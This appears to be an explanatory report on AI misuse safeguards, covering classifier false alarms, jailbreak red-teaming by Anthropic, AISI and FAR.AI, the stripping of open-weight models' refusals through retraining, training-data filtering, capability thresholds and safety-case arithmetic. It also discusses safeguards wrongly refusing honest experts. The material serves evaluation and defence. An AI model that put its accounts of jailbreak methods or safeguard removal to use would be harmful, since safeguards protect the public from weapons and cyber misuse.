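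Raising the catch rate to 100% would hardly change this, because it would add only half a harmful conversation. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would help much more, cutting false alarms from 10,000 to about 1,000. A second, more careful classifier that examines only the flagged conversations can have a similar effect. If it kept 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly kept 1% of the harmless ones, about nine harmful conversations and 100 false alarms would remain.

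Companies can also match their response to the strength of the evidence. Blocking one answer does an honest user little harm, but a ban or a report to the police could do a lot, so these call for more than one flag. Suppose a company bans anyone with at least three flags in 20 conversations. If each harmless conversation independently has a 0.1% chance of being flagged, an honest user has about a one in a million chance of being banned.

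Some users are more likely than others to set off false alarms. A virologist's ordinary questions resemble dangerous ones, so each of their conversations might have a 5% chance of setting off a false alarm. Under the same rule, the virologist would have a 7.5% chance of being banned.

### What each kind of test can establish

Developers can run the same automated set of stored attacks on every version of a system, which lets them check quickly and at little expense whether an update has weakened it. Cunningham and colleagues ran their probes on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human testing, and roughly 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the best probe. However, a low success rate on stored attacks is weak evidence of how a system will handle new ones, because human attackers can change their approach when an attack fails.

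Expert red teams adapt their attacks as they test. They can prove that a weakness exists by finding one, but failing to find one in the time available doesn't prove that there are none. The Frontier Model Forum reports that many developers give testers at least the resources they expect attackers to have, which makes a failure more informative. A company's own team knows how the system works but may share the blind spots of the people who built it.

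Public bounties pay anyone who reports a jailbreak, which attracts people with methods the company would not have thought of. But the best attackers may not take part, because they can earn more elsewhere or fear legal trouble. In Anthropic's programme, for example, no bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for one version of its classifiers in 569,000 attempts, but expert testers outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

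Government institutes can have one team test many companies' models over several years, so their results are easier to compare. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the leader of AISI's red team, said that his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse but only about ten minutes on other harmful topics. Over six months, the time needed for some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours. The testers presumably became more skilled over that period, so these times may understate how much the safeguards improved.

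Davies attributes the gains to developers' effort and investment. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. More capable models were only slightly harder to jailbreak, so a company cannot expect its next model to be safer just because it is more capable.

AISI has continued to find weaknesses in 2026. In February, it announced an automated technique that could get past the best-defended systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that Davies' team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The team shares such findings with the company so it can fix the weakness.

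The institutes' results are harder to compare with one another. According to Raconteur, OpenAI and Anthropic have objected that AISI and its American counterpart do not use standardised tests. Outside assessors can also check a developer's tests by repeating them or reviewing the documents. But the Frontier Model Forum warns in another report, on third-party assessment, that documents describe the intended design, which may differ from the system the company is running. It also lists a common reasoning error for reviewers to look for: treating a lack of evidence of a weakness as evidence that there is none.

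### Anthropic's classifier programme

Cunningham and colleagues, all Anthropic employees, report results for four versions of the company's classifiers. Testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A jailbreak that worked on at least six of the questions counted as a high-risk failure.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk failures | Failures per million attempts | Share of real queries flagged |
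|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Classifier that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last version. The only high-risk failure took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions in even half the detail of an unprotected model. The improvement in robustness over the previous generation is less certain than it looks in the table. If the two versions were equally strong, a difference at least this favourable to the newer one would occur by chance about 15% of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payments during the programme, so the rates are not strictly comparable.

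The reduction in computing power is much clearer. The probe examines all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the larger classifier. The whole system needs 3.5% as much computing power as the previous generation, which makes it easier for a company to run it on all its traffic.

To measure wrongful refusals, Anthropic ran the last version on a month of real queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block any. It flagged 0.05% of them. Anthropic compares this with the rate in its original 2025 study, 0.38%, which was almost eight times as high. But the previous-generation system in the new comparison flagged only 0.073%, so the rate fell by about a third from that version, and the two intermediate versions flagged fewer queries than the last one. Because the 0.05% includes any harmful queries that the system flagged correctly, it is an upper limit on the rate of wrongful refusals.

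### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published on 29 July, compares four companies' safeguards under the same conditions. The researchers collected more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and wrote software to combine them. They ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones against each model, according to the non-profit's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026).

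| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random search | Universal jailbreaks with expert guidance | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. The dollar figures assume an attacker with little skill who already has FAR.AI's software, so a real attacker might spend more if they had to build their own tools, or less if they were more skilled.

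The figure for the two strongest models is a lower limit, because the search never succeeded. Even if none of 1,000 random attacks succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.3%. FAR.AI held some attacks back, and it calls the result "a floor, not a clean bill of health". AISI's experience suggests that a skilled team inventing new methods might still get through.

The announcement gives no rate of wrongful refusals. A model that refused every question about biology would do as well in that domain as one that could tell a vaccine researcher from an attacker. FAR.AI also had a prior connection to at least one of the companies it ranked: it had tested versions of Anthropic's classifiers, and Cunningham and colleagues thank it for that work.

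Differences in safeguards between models limit how much misuse any single company can prevent. An attacker whom Claude refuses can try Grok, and people can remove the safeguards from models they have downloaded, as a later section discusses. When several models can provide the same information, the least protected one may determine how easily an attacker can get it.

### What the 89.6% figure measures

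In a study of novices working on biology problems, Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of the participants with access to models "reported little difficulty" getting dual-use information despite safeguards. This result measures something different from the hours that expert testers need, so the two need not conflict.

The researchers never asked participants directly how hard it was to get past the safeguards. Participants wrote a free-form reflection after each task, and none of the suggested topics mentioned safeguards, although one was times when the model was unhelpful or frustrating. A language model then labelled the reflections and found complaints about safety filters or refusals for 10.4%. The 89.6% are the rest, which the main text describes more accurately as giving "no indication of difficulty overcoming safeguards".

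Participants had several models to choose from, so someone who met a refusal and switched to another model might not have thought it worth mentioning. Refusals did occur in the study. When the researchers tested four models alone on the long virology task, two refused most or all of the prompts.

The labels also seem unreliable. The label "LLM refusal" appears for 24.7% of the group with models, but also for 22.1% of the control group, which had no models. The percentages for the model group all fit a total of 77, although the whole study had only 57 participants, so the study probably counted some people more than once.

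The figure also does not show that safeguards would fail to stop an attacker. Many of the questions were about laboratory problems that a legitimate scientist might ask about, so a safeguard that let them through may have been working as its developer intended. The models also date from mid-2025, and only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, to which Anthropic had applied stricter protections. The study does suggest that safeguards rarely hindered novices who wanted help with dual-use biology, which is a reason to test narrower and more dangerous requests with people of the same background.

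### The cost to honest experts and trusted access

Even when the average rate of wrongful refusals is low, a few people may be refused often. If one query in 1,000 came from a biologist working on pathogens, and the 0.05% of queries that Anthropic flagged all came from this group, half of the biologists' queries would go unanswered. Cunningham and colleagues do not break down flags by type of user, but they found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did, even though they had set all the classifiers to flag 0.1% of a general collection of chats.

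Security researchers have the same problem, as Hugging Face's staff found when investigating the July intrusion. Refusals that delay such work can help an attacker, so they may reduce safety as well as convenience.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong answers might deter attackers better than refusals, since an attacker who is refused knows to look elsewhere. In the earlier example, however, about 1,000 honest people would receive a deliberately false answer for every attacker who did. Some might be doctors or vaccine researchers, who could act on it without knowing it was wrong. After a refusal, they could at least consult another source.

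Trusted-access schemes are a better solution. A company checks who a user is and what the work involves, then gives approved people a version with fewer restrictions. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of verified medical researchers who need to discuss a pathogen's characteristics to develop a vaccine. If 90% of the 10,000 false alarms in the earlier example came from people who could join such a scheme, removing those people from the general screening would leave 1,000 false alarms. The company could then apply stricter rules to everyone else with less disruption to honest experts.

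Approval creates new risks, because a criminal who steals an approved account gets the less restricted model. The forum therefore suggests that companies require good security from approved users and look for unusual activity, such as access from an unexpected country. But people who handle classified or confidential material may not accept close monitoring. Identity checks also reduce everyone's privacy and may shut out independent researchers.

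Tests of the public product do not show how well an approval scheme keeps attackers out. To test that, a separate team would have to try to obtain approval dishonestly or get into an approved user's account. Clymer and colleagues propose a similar test for ordinary identity checks. They note that some methods a criminal would use are illegal, so the developer may have to rely on expert judgement for those.

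## Experiments on open-weight models

A developer can ban an attacker from a hosted model or fix the weakness the attacker found. Neither remedy works on a model that people have downloaded, so any protection has to be in the weights, the model's trained parameters. Researchers have tried to build in this protection by keeping dangerous material out of the training data, and by training finished models to keep their safeguards when someone alters them. The protection from the first method has lasted much longer in tests, but a user can still supply the missing material.

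Open-weight models suit outside research because researchers don't need the developer's permission to study them. They can retrain a model, examine its internal calculations, and keep the same version for years. A hosted model may change or disappear between tests, and then nobody can repeat the result.

Attackers have the same freedom. AISI points out that a developer who releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor its users, control who has access, or withdraw it. The developer can publish a safer version, but people can keep using the old one. Refusal training stays in the weights, but users can often reverse it easily, and it hardly hindered AISI's own cyber tests of recent open models.

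### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge intact, so *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that had never learned the material would be harder to misuse. AISI collaborated on the work with EleutherAI, a non-profit research group.

The researchers filtered the training data in two stages. A program first searched each document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and kept the roughly 92% of documents that contained fewer than two. A small classifier then screened the rest. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more blocklisted terms.

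They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. All the models had the same design and were trained on the same amount of text, so comparing them isolates the effect of the filter much better than comparing two companies' models would.

O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP, the public benchmark described earlier. A model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that did not show the options together, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models' scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

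The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material, even after 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens of related scientific text. Earlier defences had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Even harmless retraining on encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's processing of chosen topics. The same retraining did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

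However, 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the models' original training text. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who could manage this much retraining could cheaply do more. They think the main obstacle would be finding good material, since even the WMDP questions and documents were expensive to produce, and real weapons material would be harder to obtain. Nobody has established how much effort this would take.

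### What a filtered model can still do

A model can use information it never learned if the user includes it in the request. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at this, as intended. But no combination of defences withstood an attack that both retrained the model and supplied the text.

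O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model with a search tool probably adds little in such cases, because a person could do the same search. Zhang and colleagues' study offers some support for this, since models did not help novices on the long virology task when they already had the relevant paper. But this was one task, and a more capable model might explain a paper that a novice could not follow. An expert who already has the documents may also want help applying them, and filtering does not prevent a model from giving that help.

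Filtering training data seems to work better against some harms than others. Reducing the amount of toxic text in the data has not consistently made models harder to turn towards harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies. If they are right, filtering would do little against fraud, because a model can learn to write a persuasive message from almost any collection of text.

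The researchers also tried adding false biology to the training data, expecting it to make the facts removed by filtering harder to learn. The false data gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous-knowledge test.

### Later experiments on filtering

A filter that removes whole documents also removes harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They lacked the resources to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while keeping related biology.

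After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to a thirtyfold reduction in computing power. The figure of 7,000 appears to be an extrapolation, because the computing power used to train their models varied by only about a factor of 100. The token-filtered model also scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

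The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because frontier models are far larger. But results from a model with 1.8 billion parameters do not show whether a frontier model could work out missing facts from the science it has learned.

Removing only part of the biology material from a model's training data may do little to reduce its knowledge of biology. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025. It found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and was trained without this reduction. One possible reason is that many facts appear in several documents. If a fact appears in ten documents and each has a 50% chance of removal, all ten will be removed only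 about once in 1,000 cases.

### Making safeguards survive alteration

Other defences act on a model that has already learned the dangerous material. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well refusals survive when someone alters the model. It covered 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions with added defences. Each model underwent nine kinds of alteration, with up to 40 settings for each pairing of model and alteration. An alteration counted only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general test. This condition excluded models that might comply with every request but were too badly damaged to be useful to an attacker.

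All 21 models lost their safeguards under at least one alteration. In the worst case, each scored above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully it complied with harmful requests. The scale reflects how specific and convincing an answer is, so a detailed but wrong answer could also score highly. The result shows that the refusals failed, but not that each altered model could help someone carry out an attack.

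Honest users can cause the same damage by accident. A business that retrains a model on its own documents may weaken the model's refusals without noticing, so a safety test of the original release may not apply to the retrained version.

Independent tests also tend to find that defences are less durable than first claimed. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that researchers often report defences lasting thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, although independent testers had found that the best lasted only several hundred. The 10,000-step result for filtering comes from the team that built the filter, so it needs independent testing too. TamperBench does not provide this, because it concentrates on refusals. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models were ten times as resistant to retraining as a leading method for removing knowledge after training, which supports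 filtering in general but not the 10,000-step figure.

### Testing the worst case before release

A developer cannot recall an open model, so testing only the version it plans to publish is not enough. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI made altered versions to estimate what a capable attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They trained one version to stop refusing requests, and others to perform as well as possible in biology or hacking. OpenAI did not release any of these versions.

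The company compared these versions with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can meaningfully help novices create known threats.

The altered model's refusals fell to almost zero, and its scores on general tests did not drop. On OpenAI's own biology tests, it beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse than o3 on the rest. On four tests from SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model with web access.

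Extra training helped less with hacking. No model, including o3, completed any of five simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. An attacker might be able to make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but would risk detection on a live system.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered model did not reach the High level. It also says that another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

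The study's weaknesses could bias its results in either direction. The researchers altered gpt-oss but not its open-weight rivals, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous in comparison. But they used fairly simple agent software and a limited set of training examples, and did not restore the biology documents OpenAI had filtered out, so they may have underestimated what attackers could do with the model. OpenAI was also judging its own product. Outsiders can download gpt-oss and repeat the work, although few have the budget.

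The tests indicate what a well-funded attacker could have done with gpt-oss in 2025. The weights remain available, so attackers could do more with them in later years if methods for improving finished models get better.

### How far open models lag behind

Whether a release adds much risk depends on what attackers can already use. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a framework for assessing this marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They found too little research to characterise that risk for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

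*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises six steps for assessing the risk added by releasing an open model. The assessor specifies the threat, then describes the risk and the defences that would exist without open models. The assessor then presents evidence of the risk the release adds, judges how hard it would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

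Suppose the threat is a small criminal group that has broken into a weakly defended company and wants an AI agent to take over the rest of the network. Without the new release, the group could use ordinary hacking tools, an older open model, or a closed model whose safeguards it can bypass. How far open models lag behind closed ones helps show what the release would add.

| Measurement | Lag behind closed models |
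|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability, October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability, May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, cyber, open models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, cyber, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Open models appear to be catching up in hacking, according to the AISI figures, but the gap has not narrowed on Epoch AI's general measure. The Next Web's headline, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, therefore overstates the change.

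AISI's range of 4 to 7 months comes from different tests of the same open model. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network described above, it matched a closed model from nearly seven months earlier.

A few months can make a large difference when abilities grow quickly. If the length of the cyber tasks that models can do doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, closed models that are four to seven months ahead of open ones can do tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. Progress is also uneven, and AISI warns that its figures do not predict when open models will match the unusually large jumps of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. This helps explain why CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open model for hacking at its release, yet significantly less capable than the strongest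 closed American models.

The marginal risk of an open release also depends on the closed models' safeguards. If criminals can easily get past those safeguards, an open model of similar ability mainly gives them privacy and lower costs. If the safeguards are strong, the open model may give criminals an ability they could not otherwise use.

An open model's lower cost could matter even if the model is less capable. AISI put the cost of a full attempt at The Last Ones at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude, although each would typically not get as far.

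Clark (2026) worries in *Import AI 465* that the shrinking lag leaves defenders less time to prepare, though he co-founded Anthropic, which competes with open models. For some attacks, defenders may have much less time than the lag suggests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes but had not yet delivered them to users.

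Wallace and colleagues recommend judging absolute as well as marginal risk, because small increases can add up over a series of releases. On Epoch AI's general index, gpt-oss scored 140.8 and o3, the model OpenAI used as its reference, scored 147.3. Kimi K2.6, an open model released about eight months after gpt-oss, scored 151.6. Open models had probably overtaken o3 by then, although the margins of error for Kimi and o3 overlap and the index does not measure dangerous ability.

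### The dispute over release

Supporters of open release can point to the July intrusion, when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 for its investigation because the filters on hosted models had blocked its staff. The company's chief executive, Clement Delangue, argues in The Next Web that a system that stops one attack can help fend off millions more. In the same article, Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities, replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware group can.

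Trusted-access schemes could give capable models only to defenders, but the developer would decide who counts as a defender and could change the model or end the service. Kapoor and colleagues list competition, innovation and more widely distributed decision-making power among the benefits of open models. AISI adds that organisations can run them without sending data to the provider. A hospital with confidential records might value this even if a hosted model were more capable.

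Researchers can learn a good deal about why safeguards fail from an older model, but they may need the most capable one available to investigate a sophisticated attack. The case for releasing a new open-weight model is therefore stronger if existing ones are inadequate for legitimate research.

Opponents of releasing weights emphasise that a developer can delay publication but cannot reverse it. Waiting disadvantages honest users, and it protects the public only until another company releases a similar model. That may take only a few months, but defenders could use the time to fix weaknesses.

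A company can also offer a model as a hosted service before releasing its weights, which gives outsiders time to test it. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. CAISI and AISI assessed its hacking abilities in between, though TechInformed reports that the hosting set-up limited them to a selection of tests. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, and Moonshot later released the weights. The White House's voluntary framework provides for reviews of the cyber risk of certain closed models, but The Next Web reports that it does not yet cover open ones.

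## Safety cases and capability thresholds

Before releasing a model, a developer has to turn test results, trials and forecasts into a decision, and most large developers have published rules for doing so. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies have safety policies, and nine of them set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. Once a model passes a threshold, the company needs reason to believe that its safeguards are strong enough. It can present its reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

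### What triggers stronger safeguards

The table paraphrases the misuse thresholds that Anterola and colleagues collected from three companies' policies.

| Company | Biology and chemistry, lower level | Biology and chemistry, upper level | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process without people | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws. Critical: does this alone against many hardened critical systems, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets |
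| Anthropic (April 2026) | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | CB-2: significantly helps stronger groups, such as teams with experts, cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | None |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | None | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

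OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for a model at the High level, and during development as well for a model at the Critical level. Both levels are designed around severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

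GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said on 7 August 2026 that the company could not rule out abilities at that level, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed them on 1 September. Because Astra might have seen some of ExploitBench's flaws during training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in the same browser component. Astra exploited them far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and also used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded from the combined evidence that Astra met the Critical threshold, which requires only one of the two conditions in the table.

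The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company had already paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion, and it held back its largest run until 28 August, but it continued smaller-scale work on Astra under stricter controls. It released the model on 3 September. Whether this complied with the framework depends on what counts as specifying the safeguards. OpenAI says they must cover malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model, and it describes how it tested them, but its announcement gives no general standard that an outsider could apply. An earlier commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, complained that the framework was not much of a commitment and that OpenAI had yet to work out its response to Critical models. In August the company promised to revise the framework,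 most of which dated back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Anthropic's two levels differ in the attacker and the scale of the harm. In May 2025, the company provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed CB-1, as a precaution. It judged that Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview had not crossed CB-2, but conceded that the wording of CB-2, read literally, would cover Opus 4.7 and "many models already". Anthropic considers that reading too literal and expects to revise the text.

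Anthropic's current policy does not name the test results that would show that a capability threshold has been crossed. The company previously treated a doubling of scores in its uplift trials as a warning sign. According to Anterola and colleagues, the measured uplift was 1.82 times with Opus 4 and 1.97 times with Opus 4.5, and Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and reported without confidence intervals, so the true uplift with Opus 4.5 may have been 2 times or more.

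The three companies define their lower biological levels similarly but their cyber thresholds differently. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on how much harm a model would add compared with a world without generative AI, whereas OpenAI's depend on what the model can do. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level but not Google DeepMind's threshold, for instance if few attackers had access to it. Anthropic dropped the cyberattack category from its policy in February 2026. Two months later, OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards, while Mythos Preview, which did better than GPT-5.5 on AISI's cyber range The Last Ones, triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy, so Anthropic could take precautions but its policy did not require them.

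### Proposals for common thresholds

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum, which any company could exceed with stricter rules. At the lowest level for cyberattacks, a company would have to strengthen its safeguards if its model's completion rate on The Last Ones was distinguishable from zero, given a limit of 100 million tokens, fixed software and a preset number of attempts. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would both have triggered stronger safeguards under this rule. Higher levels would cover finding flaws without human help and breaking into hardened targets.

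The proposal requires the lower end of an exact confidence interval to be above zero, so that one lucky run can't decide the result. But the lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once, so a single run can still decide it. Kimi K3, for example, finished one attempt in ten, which puts the lower end at about 0.25%. Chance can also hide an ability, because a model that succeeds only occasionally may fail all ten attempts. Requiring a lower end above 5% would take three successes in ten, but companies could then dispute the 5% threshold, and Anterola and colleagues wanted to avoid such disputes.

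They also estimate that releasing a model as capable as Mythos Preview to the general public would add $67.9 billion of cyber damage a year, nearly three quarters of it from phishing, business email fraud and ordinary malware. To keep the added damage below $1 billion a year, access restrictions would have to cut attackers' effective use of the model to about 1.5% of what it would be under public access. The researchers guessed most of the inputs themselves and assumed that AI gives defenders no benefit. The $1 billion threshold comes from a California law that applies it to a single incident, not a year's total. The calculation is more useful for showing what an auditor should measure, such as how often identity checks fail, than for predicting losses.

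For biological weapons, they could only describe the rule they would want. It would apply if a model at least doubled the chance of completing an attack in the most pessimistic tenth of simulated scenarios, mainly by helping at the practical stages that stop most attackers today. Nobody has yet produced the estimates for those stages.

A common threshold would also need someone to enforce it. California can penalise a company for breaking its own published framework, but not for having a weaker one than its competitors. In a statement on 30 November 2026, OpenAI called for shared thresholds that a company could cross only after proving its safeguards were adequate, according to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (РБК-Україна). The proposal is about people losing control of systems far more intelligent than themselves,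 not misuse, and OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on how well developers can monitor their models.

### Two ways to argue that a model is safe

Shah and colleagues describe two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model cannot give an attacker enough help to cause severe harm, even without safeguards. The evidence is that the model does poorly on benchmarks, agent tests and trials that a dangerous model should do well on. The developer can't make this argument once it cannot rule out the dangerous ability, as happened with Astra and hacking.

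The developer then has to use the results of red teaming to argue that the safeguards will hold. Shah and colleagues recommend giving the red team advantages that a real attacker would lack, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because attackers may put in much more effort than the red team. They acknowledge that although red teaming can show how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, researchers still need to work out how this difficulty relates to overall risk.

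Clymer and colleagues offer a way to connect the two. Their hypothetical developer sets a limit on the harm its model may add in an average year. It then defends three claims: the model can exceed the limit only by helping novices along one identified pathway, the safeguards keep that help below the limit, and the company will maintain the safeguards throughout the model's release. Companies have begun to adopt the format. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of training or release.

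### From red-team hours to expected harm

The calculation starts with the red team's results, which show how many hours people need to get a given number of harmful requests past the safeguards. Suppose an attacker needs answers to r requests and would make Q of them a day with an unprotected model, so that the work takes r/Q days. If getting those requests past the safeguards takes an additional E(r) days, then:

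p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Each p is the chance that an attack succeeds after the stated number of days. The safeguards delay the attacker but do not reduce what the attacker can eventually achieve.

A delay prevents harm only if people give up, so the developer also needs to know how long attackers persist. Clymer and colleagues count an attempt only if someone spends more than two weeks on it, and they rely on expert judgement for how long attempts last. The expected harm per year is:

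R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the average damage when one succeeds, and f(t) describes how long attackers keep trying. The integral is the average chance of success across all of them. The developer works out R with the safeguarded model and again without any model, and the difference is the harm the model adds. (In the paper, the formula for the second case contains the success curve for the unprotected model, apparently by mistake.)

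The red team continues its work after release, searching the internet and black markets for new jailbreaks as an attacker would. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if a jailbreak suddenly made the safeguards useless. With their example inputs, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, because attackers still had to do the rest of the work.

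The one-month figure is arbitrary and would be far too long for some cyberattacks, since GPT-6.2 Astra typically solved Zero Energy in less than a day. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open problem.

### A worked example

All the inputs in this example are invented. Ten people a year make a serious attempt, and each success kills 1,000 people. The developer's limit is 100 added deaths a year. The red team finds that every hour of useful work with the model requires another hour of evading safeguards, so an attacker needs six months to make the progress they would make in three with an unprotected model. Nobody succeeds in six weeks or less, even with the unprotected model.

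| Time before giving up | Share of attackers | Success without the model | Success with the unprotected model | Success with the safeguarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 70% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 6 months | 20% | 1% | 6% | 2% |
| 12 months | 10% | 3% | 12% | 6% |
| Average across attackers | | 0.5% | 3.8% | 1.0% |

Without the model, ten attempts are made a year and each has a 0.5% chance of success, which gives 0.05 expected successes and 50 expected deaths a year. The unprotected model raises expected deaths to 380 a year, and the safeguarded model raises them to 100. The safeguarded model therefore adds 50 expected deaths a year, half of what the developer allows. The safeguards help most against the 70% of people who give up after three months, none of whom succeed when the safeguards are in place.

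Changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Change | Added deaths per year |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| 20% of attackers persist for a year and 60% for three months | 80 |
| Twice as many attempts | 100 |
| Twice as many deaths per success | 100 |
| Evading the safeguards takes half as long | 143 |
| The safeguards fail completely | 330 |
| Ten times as many attempts | 500 |

The fifth row assumes that the chance of success rises steadily between the times in the first table. Among the twofold changes, an error in the red team's estimate has the largest effect. It nearly triples the added harm and puts the model over the limit, because more of the attackers who would have given up early now succeed.

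But an error about the safeguards cannot raise the result above 330, while an error about the number of attempts can. If the developer's estimate of attempts could be wrong by a factor of ten, that uncertainty matters more than anything the red team could find.

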